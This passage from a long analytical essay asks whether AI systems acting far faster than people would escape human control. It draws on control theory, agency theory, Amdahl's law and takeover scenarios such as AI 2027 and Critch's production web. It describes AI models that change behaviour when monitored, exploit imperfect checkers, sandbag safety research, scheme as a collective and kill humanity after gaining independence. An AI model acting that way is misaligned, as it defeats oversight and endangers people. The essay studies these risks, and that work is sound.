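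Engineers can also put a fast controller beneath a slow one. *Physical AI* (2026) describes robots whose motor and joint controllers react within microseconds to milliseconds, while other parts may learn over a whole deployment. The fast controllers keep the robot upright, so the person in charge doesn't have to. Leong and Doyle suggest an experiment that shows this arrangement in the human body. Your hand blurs if you shake it in front of your face, because you are tracking it with slow visual feedback. It stays much sharper if you hold it still and shake your head just as fast, because a quick reflex steadies your eyes.

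Late correction is often good enough when errors don't build on each other. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) studies a controller that adjusts itself using the losses from earlier rounds to keep the average loss near a target. If each loss is reported up to D rounds late, the guarantee on the average loss after t rounds weakens only by an amount proportional to D/(t + 1), so a ten-round delay that matters at round 20 has almost no effect by round 10,000.

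A good average does not help, however, if one of the losses is irreversible. For example, a company that can restore an agent's files from a backup still cannot recall emails the agent has sent.

Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about the pace of AI development. They compare τ_AI, the typical time between important changes in what deployed AI systems can do, with τ_response, the time needed to assess a change and put adequate safeguards in place. Neither quantity measures how fast an agent acts. If developers release a significantly more capable model every two months and a proper assessment takes six, τ_AI is less than τ_response.

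They warn that this inequality does not show that the safeguards are inadequate, because existing restrictions may already cover the new capabilities and a developer can delay a release until the assessment is finished. It also does not show that the gap between capability and control is widening, since that depends on how large each change is and how much the safeguards improve. They write the gap as capability minus control, but point out that there is no common scale for measuring the two. A gap could already be unsafe without widening, and a widening one could still leave an adequate margin for some time.

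### How well does the mathematics fit AI agents?

The queue model fits best, because people can count actions and time their reviews. The growth formula also fits some failures of AI agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes "contamination", in which an agent stores a mistake and reuses it, and "cascade", in which one error affects several later steps. Both can make errors multiply. But people can't use e^(λτ) to forecast that growth until they measure λ for a particular agent doing a particular job, and errors in real work may grow in bursts, level off or stop when the job ends.

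The error is also harder to define for governments, companies and other systems that no engineer designed than for a stick, whose tilt is a single number that anyone can see. Chin and colleagues extend the idea of control to such systems by defining it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They divide the control loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention, any of which can come too late. People may rely on indicators that lag behind events, or act at the wrong moment. This list of failures is useful, but it doesn't yield a threshold like λτ < 1.

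The process may change while people are trying to control it, so a reviewer who learned how an AI agent behaved last month may misjudge how it behaves now. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) models AI agents that learn, use tools and change their own decision rules inside a feedback loop. It leaves for future work the question of when such a loop stays stable as the agent adapts, switches controllers or updates its objectives.

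Most important, an AI agent, unlike a falling stick, may adapt to its controller. Chin and colleagues note that Meta's 2026 safety policy lists being aware of monitors and selectively changing behaviour in response to them among the capabilities that could contribute to a loss of control. The controller's measurements could then look best when they are least reliable. An adapting agent might also find the rare disturbance that the controller handles worst, which a gust of wind would produce only by chance.

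A result from Sienicki and Sienicki shows how this could happen without hostile intent. Suppose a checker scores an agent's possible strategies, and no score is wrong by more than ε. Then the strategy with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best one. But this guarantee requires the scores to be that accurate for every strategy the agent could choose. If people have tested the checker only on ordinary behaviour, an agent that searches for high scores may find a strategy that the checker scores far too high, and a more capable agent may find one that a weaker agent would miss.

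Adaptation can also make control easier. A falling stick keeps falling while a person reacts, but developers can build an agent that stops and asks before an irreversible step. The process then pauses while the person responds, so a slow answer delays the work without letting the error grow.

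## How has a world run at machine speed been modelled?

The equations of control theory require a measurable error and the rate at which it grows, and nobody has either for a whole society. To explore what would happen if much of the world ran faster than people do, writers have instead used a film clip, a short story, an economist's forecast, a set of linked scenarios and a month-by-month fictional history. Each specifies who is fast and roughly how fast, then works out what happens to those who are slow.

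### People as plants

Over some 12 years of explaining AI risk, Andrew Critch found that people would ask for a single story of how AI goes wrong, think of a way to avoid that particular story, and go back to believing there was no risk. He devised his slow-motion argument to start with a general picture instead. After showing the slow-motion film of the stopping train, he asks listeners to imagine a year in which AI systems all over the world act ten million times faster than people, which amounts to ten million years for the systems.

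From the systems' point of view, people would be "nearly-stationary plant-like or rock-like" objects. The systems could take them apart for biofuel or carbon atoms, once they had managed to start building the equipment. Critch concludes that a digital civilisation could quickly reach a state in which no humans are left alive, much as human civilisation shows little regard for plants, wildlife or insects. (Whether people really have displaced plants is a separate question.)

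The film shows a much smaller difference in speed than the argument describes. If it slows the scene about 26 times, as one commenter estimated, the train took 4.6 seconds to stop. At the claimed 100 times, the train would have stopped in 1.2 seconds, which is implausible. A film that slowed the scene ten million times would take 116 days to show one second.

Critch had tried the argument on about 30 people and shown the film to about half of them. All of them seemed more thoughtful once he had compared people to plants, and those who saw the film spent considerably more time thinking of their own ideas about what could go wrong. These are Critch's impressions of his own conversations. They suggest that the film holds people's attention, but they are not evidence for or against the argument.

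The argument requires only many fast systems that don't care about people, not a plot or a single mastermind. Their indifference matters as much as their speed, because a fast civilisation that looked after people as gardeners look after plants would leave them alive. Critch prefers the argument to the common comparison of humans with gorillas or ants, which he thinks relies on hidden assumptions about how an AI's mind works, but indifference is also an assumption about minds. Another commenter doubted that a superintelligence would want human bodies, since better fuels and more convenient sources of carbon are plentiful. In this scenario, people have no means of control once the year begins, so any safeguard has to be in place beforehand.

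### Humanity as the fast side

Eliezer Yudkowsky had reversed the comparison in *That Alien Message*, a short story from May 2008 in which humanity is the fast side. It is set in a version of our world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one every 1.005 seconds, with each change carrying one bit of data. The flickering stops after seven weeks and 4.2 million bits, then starts again ten years later.

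The bits turn out to be frames of a video. By the second frame, physicists have good evidence that the video shows objects in a space of five dimensions, and the fifth frame looks almost exactly as they expect. Millennia later, they can see that some slow and not very bright aliens are trying to teach them the word "rock". By then people are fairly sure their universe is a simulation running on the aliens' computer, and they decide to pretend to be less intelligent than they are.

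Humanity waits another million years while the aliens explain how to reply. It then studies their psychology, persuades them to grant it internet access, and tricks a stranger into mixing the contents of vials that arrive in the post. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better machines that let humanity act in the aliens' world at a reasonable speed. All this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for humanity, so humanity runs about 60 billion times faster.

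At 60 billion times the aliens' speed, humanity does a century of research in a twentieth of a second of alien time. It takes 35 minutes of alien time to learn the aliens' psychology, get online and work out their network protocols. Yudkowsky doesn't account for the rest of the three days, but humanity probably spends most of it waiting for physical processes such as postal deliveries and laboratory work. It wins despite these delays because the aliens notice nothing during them.

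The aliens could presumably cut the connection at any moment, but like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, they never learn that they should. The story requires humanity to act as one agent, keeping its secret for nearly all of that half a billion years without any faction warning the aliens. It also requires humans to be cleverer than the aliens as well as faster. Yudkowsky wrote it mainly to show how inefficiently people use evidence, and he stresses that the aliens were not very smart even apart from their slowness. The story therefore can't show what speed would do by itself.

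Someone responding to a later video adaptation raised two further objections. The first is that the humans in the story have a whole universe in which to compute and run experiments, while an AI has only the hardware that people give it. The second is that the story's humans are the first minds the aliens have dealt with, while any dangerous AI would come after many weaker ones, whose clumsier attempts would make people wary.

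### An economy of copied minds

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gives a far more detailed forecast in *The Age of Em* (2016). His fast minds are "ems" (short for emulations), software copies of particular human brains that think and feel much as the originals did. A company can copy a good worker any number of times, so ems soon do nearly all the work, and competition among the copies drives their wages down to about the cost of running them.

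Ems can pay to run faster, and running twice as fast costs roughly twice as much. Hanson takes the typical em to run at about 1,000 times human speed. Managers run faster than their subordinates, and retired ems run slowly to save money.

He expects the em economy to double every month or so, partly by extrapolating from history. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 1,000 years when they farmed, and every 15 years or so under industry. Another jump of similar proportions would bring the doubling time down to between three weeks and three months. A typical em would experience more than 80 years in a month, so its economy would seem to it to grow more slowly than ours does to us.

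Biological humans can't compete for jobs in this world and live on their investments. People who own shares or land at the start grow rich very quickly, but those who own nothing depend on charity, relatives or insurance, and may starve.

Hanson argues that ems might let slow, unproductive people keep their property because ems would rely on the same laws and contracts to keep the peace among themselves. If they seized human property, every em would have reason to wonder whose would be taken next. They would also gain little, since humans would soon own only a small part of the economy. Hanson compares humans to today's pensioners, whom workers could rob but don't. He doesn't offer this as a guarantee. He also expects the age of em to last only a year or two of calendar time before something else follows, so a middle-aged person could easily outlive the period his argument covers.

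People could also lose influence without anyone stealing from them. If the economy doubled every month and a person's savings doubled every two months, after a year the economy would have grown 4,096-fold and the savings 64-fold. The person's share of the economy would have shrunk to a sixty-fourth of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment.

Hanson assumes many separate agents with human motives, and in his model people rely on law for protection instead of supervising the ems. The assumption about motives is the weak point today, because his forecast depends on brain emulation arriving before other forms of human-level AI, and the leading AI systems of 2026 are trained models, not copies of people. They might respect property for other reasons, but they would not have a human lifetime's experience of living under the law.

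### Competition with nobody in charge

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which Critch posted in March 2021, describes a scenario in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine causes it. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to run its course whichever agents carry out the steps. Critch's example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one gets distracted, the others walk on and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Anyone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind.

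His main example is the "production web". Companies buy software that can do most of a manager's job, and those that automate heavily close deals faster, so the others have to follow. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, in materials, construction and utilities, and retire their staff on generous terms. They switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail. Goods also become very cheap, which makes it hard to bring a case under competition law that judges companies by how they benefit consumers.

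Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines don't need, gradually run out.

Critch then changes the details, but the ending stays the same. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate as well and governments demand better reports, but countries with looser rules boom until the strict ones give way. He describes competitive pressure as a control loop that keeps the world on course towards faster production. In control theory terms, competition is the controller, and it corrects for disturbances such as a company pausing to let its staff think.

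This model doesn't assume a particular speed-up factor. A company only has to be somewhat faster than its rivals to start the next round, and Critch thinks such processes can arise whatever the speed of the agents. The machines don't have to be highly intelligent either. Critch and Krueger had argued the year before that AI could lead to human extinction without reaching human-level intelligence.

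Critch also tells a faster version of the story, in which software organisations negotiate deals by themselves. They have arrangements with almost every major company by day 150, and in the second year they cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. In a separate pair of stories, two hostile countries each install a system to detect attacks. In the first, the systems retaliate automatically. In the second, people are in the loop, but they have public orders to retaliate if the system reports an attack. One false alarm destroys everyone in both stories, because people following those orders add only a short delay.

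In the production web scenario, people remain board members and regulators for a long time, so nominal human oversight lasts until near the end. Critch recommends easing the competitive pressure and giving AI systems strong preferences against marginalising people. He regards both as valuable and arguably necessary.

One commenter asked at what point a company would use its resources against its shareholders' interests, since a company that served them would automate just as fully and trade in the same web. Shareholders need air, and they could tell their companies to protect it. Competition alone does not explain the conflict, so the story also needs companies whose real objectives nobody can inspect, which Critch does include, or owners who cannot agree to restrain all the companies at once. Another commenter found the fast versions of the story easier to believe on this point, because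 people would have to fail to coordinate for months rather than years.

*Gradual Disempowerment* also has no villain, but Kulveit and colleagues give a different cause. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, that reason weakens, and a loss of influence in one area makes it harder to defend the others. Machines that were cheaper than people but no faster could have this effect. Speed matters more in Critch's scenario, where companies drop human managers and banks largely because waiting for them costs money.

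### A scenario with dates

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. In March 2027 the company runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working 30 times faster than normal. Research on algorithms goes only four times faster, because experiments still take computer time and extra programming brings diminishing returns. By September, 300,000 copies of its successor, Agent-4, are thinking about 50 times faster than people, so they do about a year's thinking every week. Algorithmic progress is also about 50 times faster.

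The scenario assumes that humans think at ten words a second, so thinking 50 times faster means 500 words a second. OpenAI's Ultrafast service can already exceed that, writing up to 750 tokens, or roughly 560 words, a second. Writing speed doesn't measure research ability, but the scenario's thinking speeds are much lower than Critch's figure of ten million.

Its human overseers fall behind in stages. In April, people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one. If "several" means three, a checker who works every day has 60 days of checking left after a month. OpenBrain gets an older model to help, which keeps the workload manageable but leaves a weaker model supervising a stronger one. In June, researchers work in shifts around the clock to keep up, and often learn that the AIs tested their latest idea three weeks earlier. Research would still slow by half without them. By September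 they can barely follow the AIs' work, and they deal with the AIs much as a board of directors deals with a company.

People's slowness is only part of the problem. Agent-4's copies act as a collective with its own aims and plan to make the next model loyal to themselves. Agent-3 becomes suspicious when adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety research, as if it had been holding back. A committee of company and government representatives then has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival two months behind. The members have evidence of the danger and time to vote, so the rival's progress puts more pressure on them than their own reaction time does.

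The scenario splits at this vote. If the company races on, people still formally approve decisions in 2030 but have little power, Lifland explains in AXRP's podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The AIs wait until robots can keep them running without human help, then kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. If the company slows down, it switches to a safer kind of AI, which turns out to be aligned, meaning it does what its makers intend. Lifland says that in this ending "we barely got by", and that it may leave power with very few people. The team tried to write a good ending that did not rely on solving alignment in two or three months, but could not make the politics realistic.

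The authors have since revised their dates several times, in both directions. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their medians were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75 per cent. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier again in August.

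The largest revision came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If METR is right, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect that an AI that a company would prefer to the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows things down. In the scenario, it arrives in August 2027.

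These revisions concern the pace of AI research and don't test the scenario's claims that overseers will lose track or that a model will plot against its makers. The group has published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to slow down. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe it as a proposal rather than a prediction.

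### Does it take one agent, and do people get hurt?

Two of the five models depend on an agent that can make a plan and hide it. In *That Alien Message* this agent is a united humanity, and in *AI 2027* it is a collective of copies. The other three models do not need such an agent. This difference affects what happens to people, because the best reasons for expecting machines to leave people alone apply only where there are many machines with different aims.

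Hanson's ems respect property because they fear each other. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland for AXRP, described a related argument by an earlier guest, Guive Assadi, in which AIs fear their successors. An AI that helped to kill off obsolete humans and take their belongings would set a precedent that better AIs might later apply to it. Lifland replied that intelligence has limits, so at some point there would be no better AI to fear. He added that if progress is fast enough, a few governments or companies might decide the future all at once, before any such balance formed. A single dominant AI would also have no rivals to fear.

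Yet having many agents does not guarantee safety. In the production web, nobody steals from anyone, and people get cheap goods and good pensions until the land and air are depleted. Property rights can protect a farmer's field from seizure, but they do little to protect the air above it because nobody owns that air.

A single hostile agent would not necessarily kill everyone either. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would do so at under 50 per cent, although many of his co-authors put it close to 50 per cent when they wrote the scenario. He argues that such an AI might keep people alive even if it cared about them only slightly, because doing so would use very few of its resources. The survivors would have no say in what happened next.

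| Model | What is fast | Is a unified agent needed? | What the slow side can still do | What becomes of the slow side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-motion argument | AI systems everywhere, 10 million times | No, only many indifferent systems | Nothing once the year begins | AI systems may use people as raw material |
| *That Alien Message* | Humanity, about 60 billion times | Yes, and it must keep a secret | Cut the connection, if it saw a reason to | Left untold |
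| *The Age of Em* | Copied human minds, typically 1,000 times | No, many ems compete | Own property and rely on the law | Owners grow rich, others may starve |
| Production web | Companies and their deals, no fixed factor | No, competition is enough | Sit on boards and regulate, with less and less effect | Comfort, then extinction |
| *AI 2027* | AI researchers, 30 and later 50 times | Yes, a collective of copies | Vote to slow down while it still matters | Extinction, or survival with power in few hands |

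## If people cannot follow the machines, have they lost control?

Losing track of events is not enough to show that people have lost control of what matters to them. Hanson's human investors cannot follow what the ems do, and the board members in Critch's production web cannot follow their companies, but the investors grow rich while the board members die.

People often control things they cannot follow in detail. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd who, with a dog, can move a whole flock without directing any single sheep. A delivery company does not decide how its drivers take a corner, but it can still get parcels to customers on time. In this account, control exists at several levels, and people who lose it at a lower level may keep it at a higher one. Chin and colleagues also cite Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which tighter control of one thing tends to loosen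 control of another. For example, a manager who dictates every step of a researcher's work may never get the solution she wanted.

A good outcome doesn't prove that anyone was in control. Chin and colleagues exclude goals that would be met anyway, since nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it to happen. An owner whose machine happens to serve her well is in control only if she could have changed what it did.

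### Control without tracking

Chin and colleagues list what control requires: goals that people can set and reset, a working control loop, enough variety in the available responses, and subordinates whose goals fit those of the whole. For someone who cannot follow a machine step by step, this suggests four practical conditions:

1. The machine starts with the right purpose, including the limits its owner takes for granted.
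2. Someone can detect drift from that purpose before the harm becomes irreversible.
3. Someone can stop or replace the machine, and can manage without it.
4. Whoever has that power still has a reason to use it.

Control also requires a reason to use it, which their list does not include. A government could keep the legal power to switch off a system but never use it, because the system funds the government.

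A compiler, the program that turns a programmer's code into instructions for a chip, meets all four conditions. Few programmers read its output, but the definition of the programming language fixes its purpose, and tests reveal most faults. A programmer who finds a fault can switch to another compiler, and has good reason to because she wants her program to work. An autopilot adjusts an aircraft's controls far more often than a pilot could follow, but the pilot can see the height and heading, can disconnect the autopilot, and has good reason to watch it because he is on board. He has less time to step in near the ground, where drift becomes irreversible sooner.

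Suppose an owner gives her savings to a fast agent, tells it to make money by buying and selling, and reads a statement once a month. At a speed-up factor of 100, the agent does more than eight years of work between statements. Her instruction doesn't specify how much risk she would accept. The agent might sell insurance against a market crash, which brings in a premium every month until the crash comes. Her statements would look excellent until one showed that a crash had wiped out her savings. She could close the account at any time, but good statements would give her little reason to, and closing it wouldn't reverse completed trades.

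Limits on what the agent can do may protect her better than more frequent statements. If she gives it £1,000 and forbids it to borrow or sell insurance, she can lose £1,000 at most. If it can borrow enough to hold ten times her deposit, a 10 per cent fall in prices wipes out the deposit, perhaps within a few hours. She understands its trading no better in the first case, but the limits let her choose the most she can lose.

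### How control slips away

No instruction covers every situation, and people usually fill the gaps by asking. Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract. In an example from Chin and colleagues, bad weather closes a road, and the delivery company has to choose between using another form of transport, delaying the delivery and cancelling it. A human driver can ring the depot, but an agent that meets thousands of such cases a day will settle most of them itself, and its decisions may together amount to a policy that no person chose.

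Small errors in a machine's goals can also compound. Suppose the trading agent loosens its own risk limit by 0.1 per cent each time it revises it. If it revises the limit once a day, the limit is 3 per cent looser after a month, but if it does so once an hour, the limit roughly doubles in that time, before the owner sees her next statement.

People may then stop taking part in the decision at all. A commenter on *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, a reply to AI Impacts' list by an anonymous AI researcher, describes a board that insists its chief executive consult an AI assistant. Each time the chief executive wrongly overrules the assistant, shareholders trust the assistant more. The company also has to wait whenever it consults the chief executive, which adds to the pressure. Chin and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI for long periods get worse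 at making decisions, and that organisations may cut staff in the false belief that AI can replace them. A company can therefore lose the people who could do the work without its AI system, even though it still has the right to replace that system.

### Why people may keep control

Computers have outpaced their owners for decades. *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, from AI Impacts, gives as its key counterargument that owning far superior software does not generally disempower people, even if the software makes many "decisions" in carrying out their will. For example, a company does not lose control to a payroll program that pays 10,000 staff overnight. This is good evidence that speed alone does not disempower people, but it is weaker evidence about AI agents, because payroll programs, like compilers, mostly meet the four conditions.

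People can also use fast tools. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022) compares AI agents with people who have equally advanced AI tools. An agent that made pictures would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with an image generator in late 2022. Grace expects agents to keep an advantage in rapid interactions and in strategic situations that change quickly, where speed threatens control most. The moment it takes to consult a tool matters very little in a large one-off decision.

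Owners and voters direct organisations they cannot follow. In *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, Grace and Young (2024) suggest that people could deal with AI systems much as they deal with companies, by tracking which are trustworthy and making them compete for users. In an earlier essay, Grace restates the standard argument for AI risk with corporations in place of AI. Corporations pursue goals that differ from human values and can do far more than any individual. Few people expect them to end human control of the future, so anyone who thinks AI will do so has to explain the difference.

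One reply in the discussion of *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* is that corporations consist of people, who have conflicting interests and can usually stop anything too objectionable. Speed is another difference, since a company that depends on its staff cannot act faster than they can. A company staffed by fast agents would have neither restraint. Even human companies are hard to control. A reader of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* points out that governments struggle to tax multinationals, which can pay teams of accountants to find loopholes, and that leaded petrol exposed half of US adults to lead in childhood.

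Chin and colleagues note that a society may no longer count as democratic if its elections are too far apart. With a 100-fold speed-up, machines would do 400 years' worth of work in a four-year term.

A more radical objection is that humanity never had control to lose. AI Impacts considers it unclear how far deliberate steering has decided whether civilisations survive. *Ten counter-arguments* calls humanity a mess of conflicting incentives that nobody really controls. This is a fair criticism of any account in which humanity is fully in control. But civilisation may have survived without anyone in charge because many people noticed particular problems and dealt with them, as governments eventually did with leaded petrol. If events moved too fast for people to follow, they could no longer correct problems in this way either.

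### Agents whom nobody can fully watch

Economists and lawyers have long studied what happens when one person (the principal) delegates to another (the agent) who knows more. A homeowner, for example, may have to take a builder's word that her old pipes need replacing. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies both the economic theory and the common law of agency to AI.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) defines "agency loss" as the gap between the outcome the principal intended and what the system does. It arises when the agent has different goals from the principal and information the principal lacks. Agency loss comes in degrees, so control can be partly lost. A homeowner whose builder replaces sound pipes wastes money, for example, but still gets working plumbing. Speed widens the gap in information because the agent does more between inspections,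 but it doesn't by itself give the agent different goals.

Robin Hanson drew a reassuring conclusion from this research in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* on Overcoming Bias. He was answering the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had imagined automated companies running off with money and automated police resisting shutdown. Hanson replied that such fears do not fit what economists know about agency failures. When principals cannot see everything that agents know and do, agents can earn "agency rents", or payments beyond what they would otherwise need to do the job, which is a much smaller problem than a takeover.

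In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson answered that agency rents measure only part of what could go wrong. Economists' models rarely include agents more intelligent than their principals, and the models are brittle, so their results may not carry over to AI. This weakens Hanson's reassurance without showing that Christiano was right.

The research can still help identify what protects a principal who cannot keep watch. A commenter on *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* explains that agency rents arise when monitoring and competition are imperfect. Speed makes monitoring harder, but an owner may still be able to switch agents, which helps only if she can eventually recognise bad service. Ajeya Cotra, whom AI Impacts quotes, imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire someone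 to run it. He can't learn from interviews, trials or references which applicants care about his interests, because the others can behave just as well until they have the job. Competition may then reward the agent that is best at seeming trustworthy.

### Is speed a cause of danger or a multiplier?

How much a machine's speed matters depends on whether people and machines share a purpose and whether people can reverse the machines' errors. If a machine does exactly what people want, making it faster only brings the benefits sooner, so speed might seem harmless unless something else is already wrong. *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)* comes close to this view. It accepts that people would probably react too late to an AI that was superintelligent, extremely fast and misaligned, but it treats speed as a spectrum with existential risk only at the far end.

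| | People can reverse the errors | People cannot reverse the errors |
|---|---|---|
| People and machines share a purpose | More work gets done, with more mistakes to clean up. A program misfiles records, and staff restore them from a backup. | An honest mistake is final before anyone can stop it. A defence system retaliates after a false alarm. |
| People and machines have different purposes | Losses mount until somebody notices, and people then recover them. An agent overcharges its owner, who gets a refund. | The harm is final and nothing in the machine's aims holds it back. Companies use up the air that people breathe. |

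The false alarm in Critch's story shows that speed can be dangerous even when machines do what people built them to do, as the two countries' retaliation systems did. A slower system with the same fault would have given someone time to check the alarm before it led to catastrophe.

The number of disasters depends on how many actions a machine takes, what share of them would do serious harm, and how often people fail to stop a harmful one. If speed changes only the number of actions, harmful actions increase in proportion to it. Suppose one action in a million would do serious harm. A machine that takes 1,000 actions a day will take a harmful one about every 1,000 days, and a machine 100 times faster will take one about every ten days.

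As machines get faster, people's chance of stopping a harmful action drops sharply at the point where the harm becomes final before they can respond. If they need ten minutes to respond, it makes little difference whether the harm becomes final in ten hours or one. If the time drops from 15 minutes to five, they can no longer stop it. The machine's speed is then a cause of the damage in the ordinary sense, because the same mistake at a slower pace would have done no lasting harm.

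Speed can also make errors harder to reverse. A bank may be able to recall a mistaken payment while the money is still in the recipient's account, but that is much harder after the money has passed through 50 others.

### Would a future that people do not steer be bad?

The final premise of the AI Impacts argument is that a future people do not steer is likely to be bad. This depends on the assumption that good futures are so rare that machines would probably not bring one about. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile in this way. If a machine accounted for everything people value except their dislike of boredom, it might repeat one perfect moment for ever.

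Grace replies in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that a face without a nose would also look badly wrong, yet AI systems trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. They learn from many examples instead of a list of features, and might learn values the same way. One of her readers objects that values are much harder to check than a picture of a face. A system that learns values from people's behaviour may also learn their mistakes. Both points are reasonable, but they don't show how close to human values a machine would have to be.

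Even if a machine's values are exactly right when it is built, they might not stay right, because people change their minds. If a slave-owning society had handed its decisions to perfectly loyal machines in 1800, the machines might still be enforcing slavery. This is a good reason for people to stay involved, even if the machines' aims are good. *Ten counter-arguments* replies that people will always help to choose the future, if only by designing the AI. But designing a machine once does not let people correct it later.

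The phrase "human lights" in the premise also implies that people agree about what is good, though Grace and Young themselves list the worry that they don't. A utilitarian, a deep ecologist and a Christian might support the same policies today, but with unlimited power each might create a future that the others would consider a terrible loss. Human control could therefore also produce a future that most people would hate, and how bad it would be to lose that control depends heavily on whether a cruel dictator or a democracy holds it.

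In June 2024, two months before the published list, AI Impacts used a weaker premise: that human efforts to maintain safety may be important for avoiding arbitrarily bad situations. This is easier to defend because it requires only that some disasters need human correction. The stronger premise, "likely to be bad", is plausible for processes that are indifferent to people, such as the production web, but it goes further than the arguments support for machines trained to care about what people care about.

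### How persuasive do people find the argument?

Few writers on AI risk had made the speed argument in this form. In *Request for AI risk quotes*, Young asked for help because the team was struggling to find proponents. The published list includes only Carlsmith for this argument, based on his point about warning signs, compared with four people for the argument that competent AI agents will pursue bad goals.

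The replies mostly question whether speed is a special problem. AI Impacts notes that the argument would justify worrying about many technologies, and that claims about something as rare as the destruction of humanity need a high standard of proof. *Ten counter-arguments* calls "very rapid" too vague, since a few months is fast for legislation but slow for a machine. It adds that AI could speed up much of people's own decision-making. A commenter on *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* expects AI to help governments detect violations of nuclear treaties, for instance by finding trucks in satellite images.

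Grace and Young also tested the arguments on about 570 Americans, as AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered", read one argument, and then gave a new estimate. In the main poll of 500 people, the average first estimate was 24 per cent and the median was 11 per cent. After reading an argument, 20 per cent of participants raised their estimates, 15 per cent lowered them and the rest left them unchanged.

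The three arguments that raised estimates most were about speed, dangerous tools and people's conflicting values. Arguments about hostile or superior machines did less well. The ranking is weak evidence even about persuasion, because the 500 participants were divided among 11 arguments, or about 45 for each. One of the 11 was a decoy arguing only that AI might contribute a lot to music. Participants rated it the third most compelling, though it was the third worst at raising estimates. In an earlier round that included counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them.

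A reader of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* wrote that they would have struggled to answer the question because they didn't know what "substantially disempowered" meant. Many things that could fit the description did not seem particularly bad to them, and certainly not as bad as extinction.

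## Would physical and social delays hold fast machines to a human pace?

Every version of the speed argument depends on fast thinking leading to fast events, but thinking is only one part of most work. A machine that designs a bridge in a second still has to wait weeks for the concrete to harden. Experiments, manufacturing and transport also take time, as does getting other people's consent, such as planning permission for a railway or volunteers for a drug trial. If enough of these slow steps are unavoidable, people will have time to see what is coming however fast the machines think.

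Doing physical work faster also takes far more energy. The energy of a moving object rises with the square of its speed, so a van travelling 100 times faster than usual needs 10,000 times as much energy to get up to speed. If it also has to do so in a hundredth of the time, its engine needs a million times the power. A robot arm's energy and power needs rise in the same way each time it starts a movement. A warehouse could switch overnight to software that runs 100 times faster, but its robots would still move at about the speed their motors allow.

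### How much a slow step costs

Gene Amdahl, an American computer designer, worked out in 1967 how much a slow step limits a whole job. Suppose a share p of the original time goes on work that becomes s times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. Amdahl's law gives the result for the job as a whole:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, explains the idea with a shopping trip. The trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the trip takes an hour and 12 minutes and is only 2.5 times faster. Even instant travel would make it only three times faster.

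A ten-year research project might consist of nine years of thinking and one year of experiments, so that p, the share spent thinking, is 0.9. If a machine thinks 1,000 times faster than the researchers, it finishes the thinking in just over three days. The whole project still takes a year and three days, so it is completed 9.9 times faster.

| Share of the work that speeds up | Overall speed-up at 10 times | At 100 times | At 1,000 times | Limit |
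|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

Amdahl's law is a strong reason to doubt that a machine that thinks a million times faster would change the world a million times faster. It is less reassuring about control, because governments could struggle to keep up with even a tenfold speed-up.

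### Can machines avoid the slow steps?

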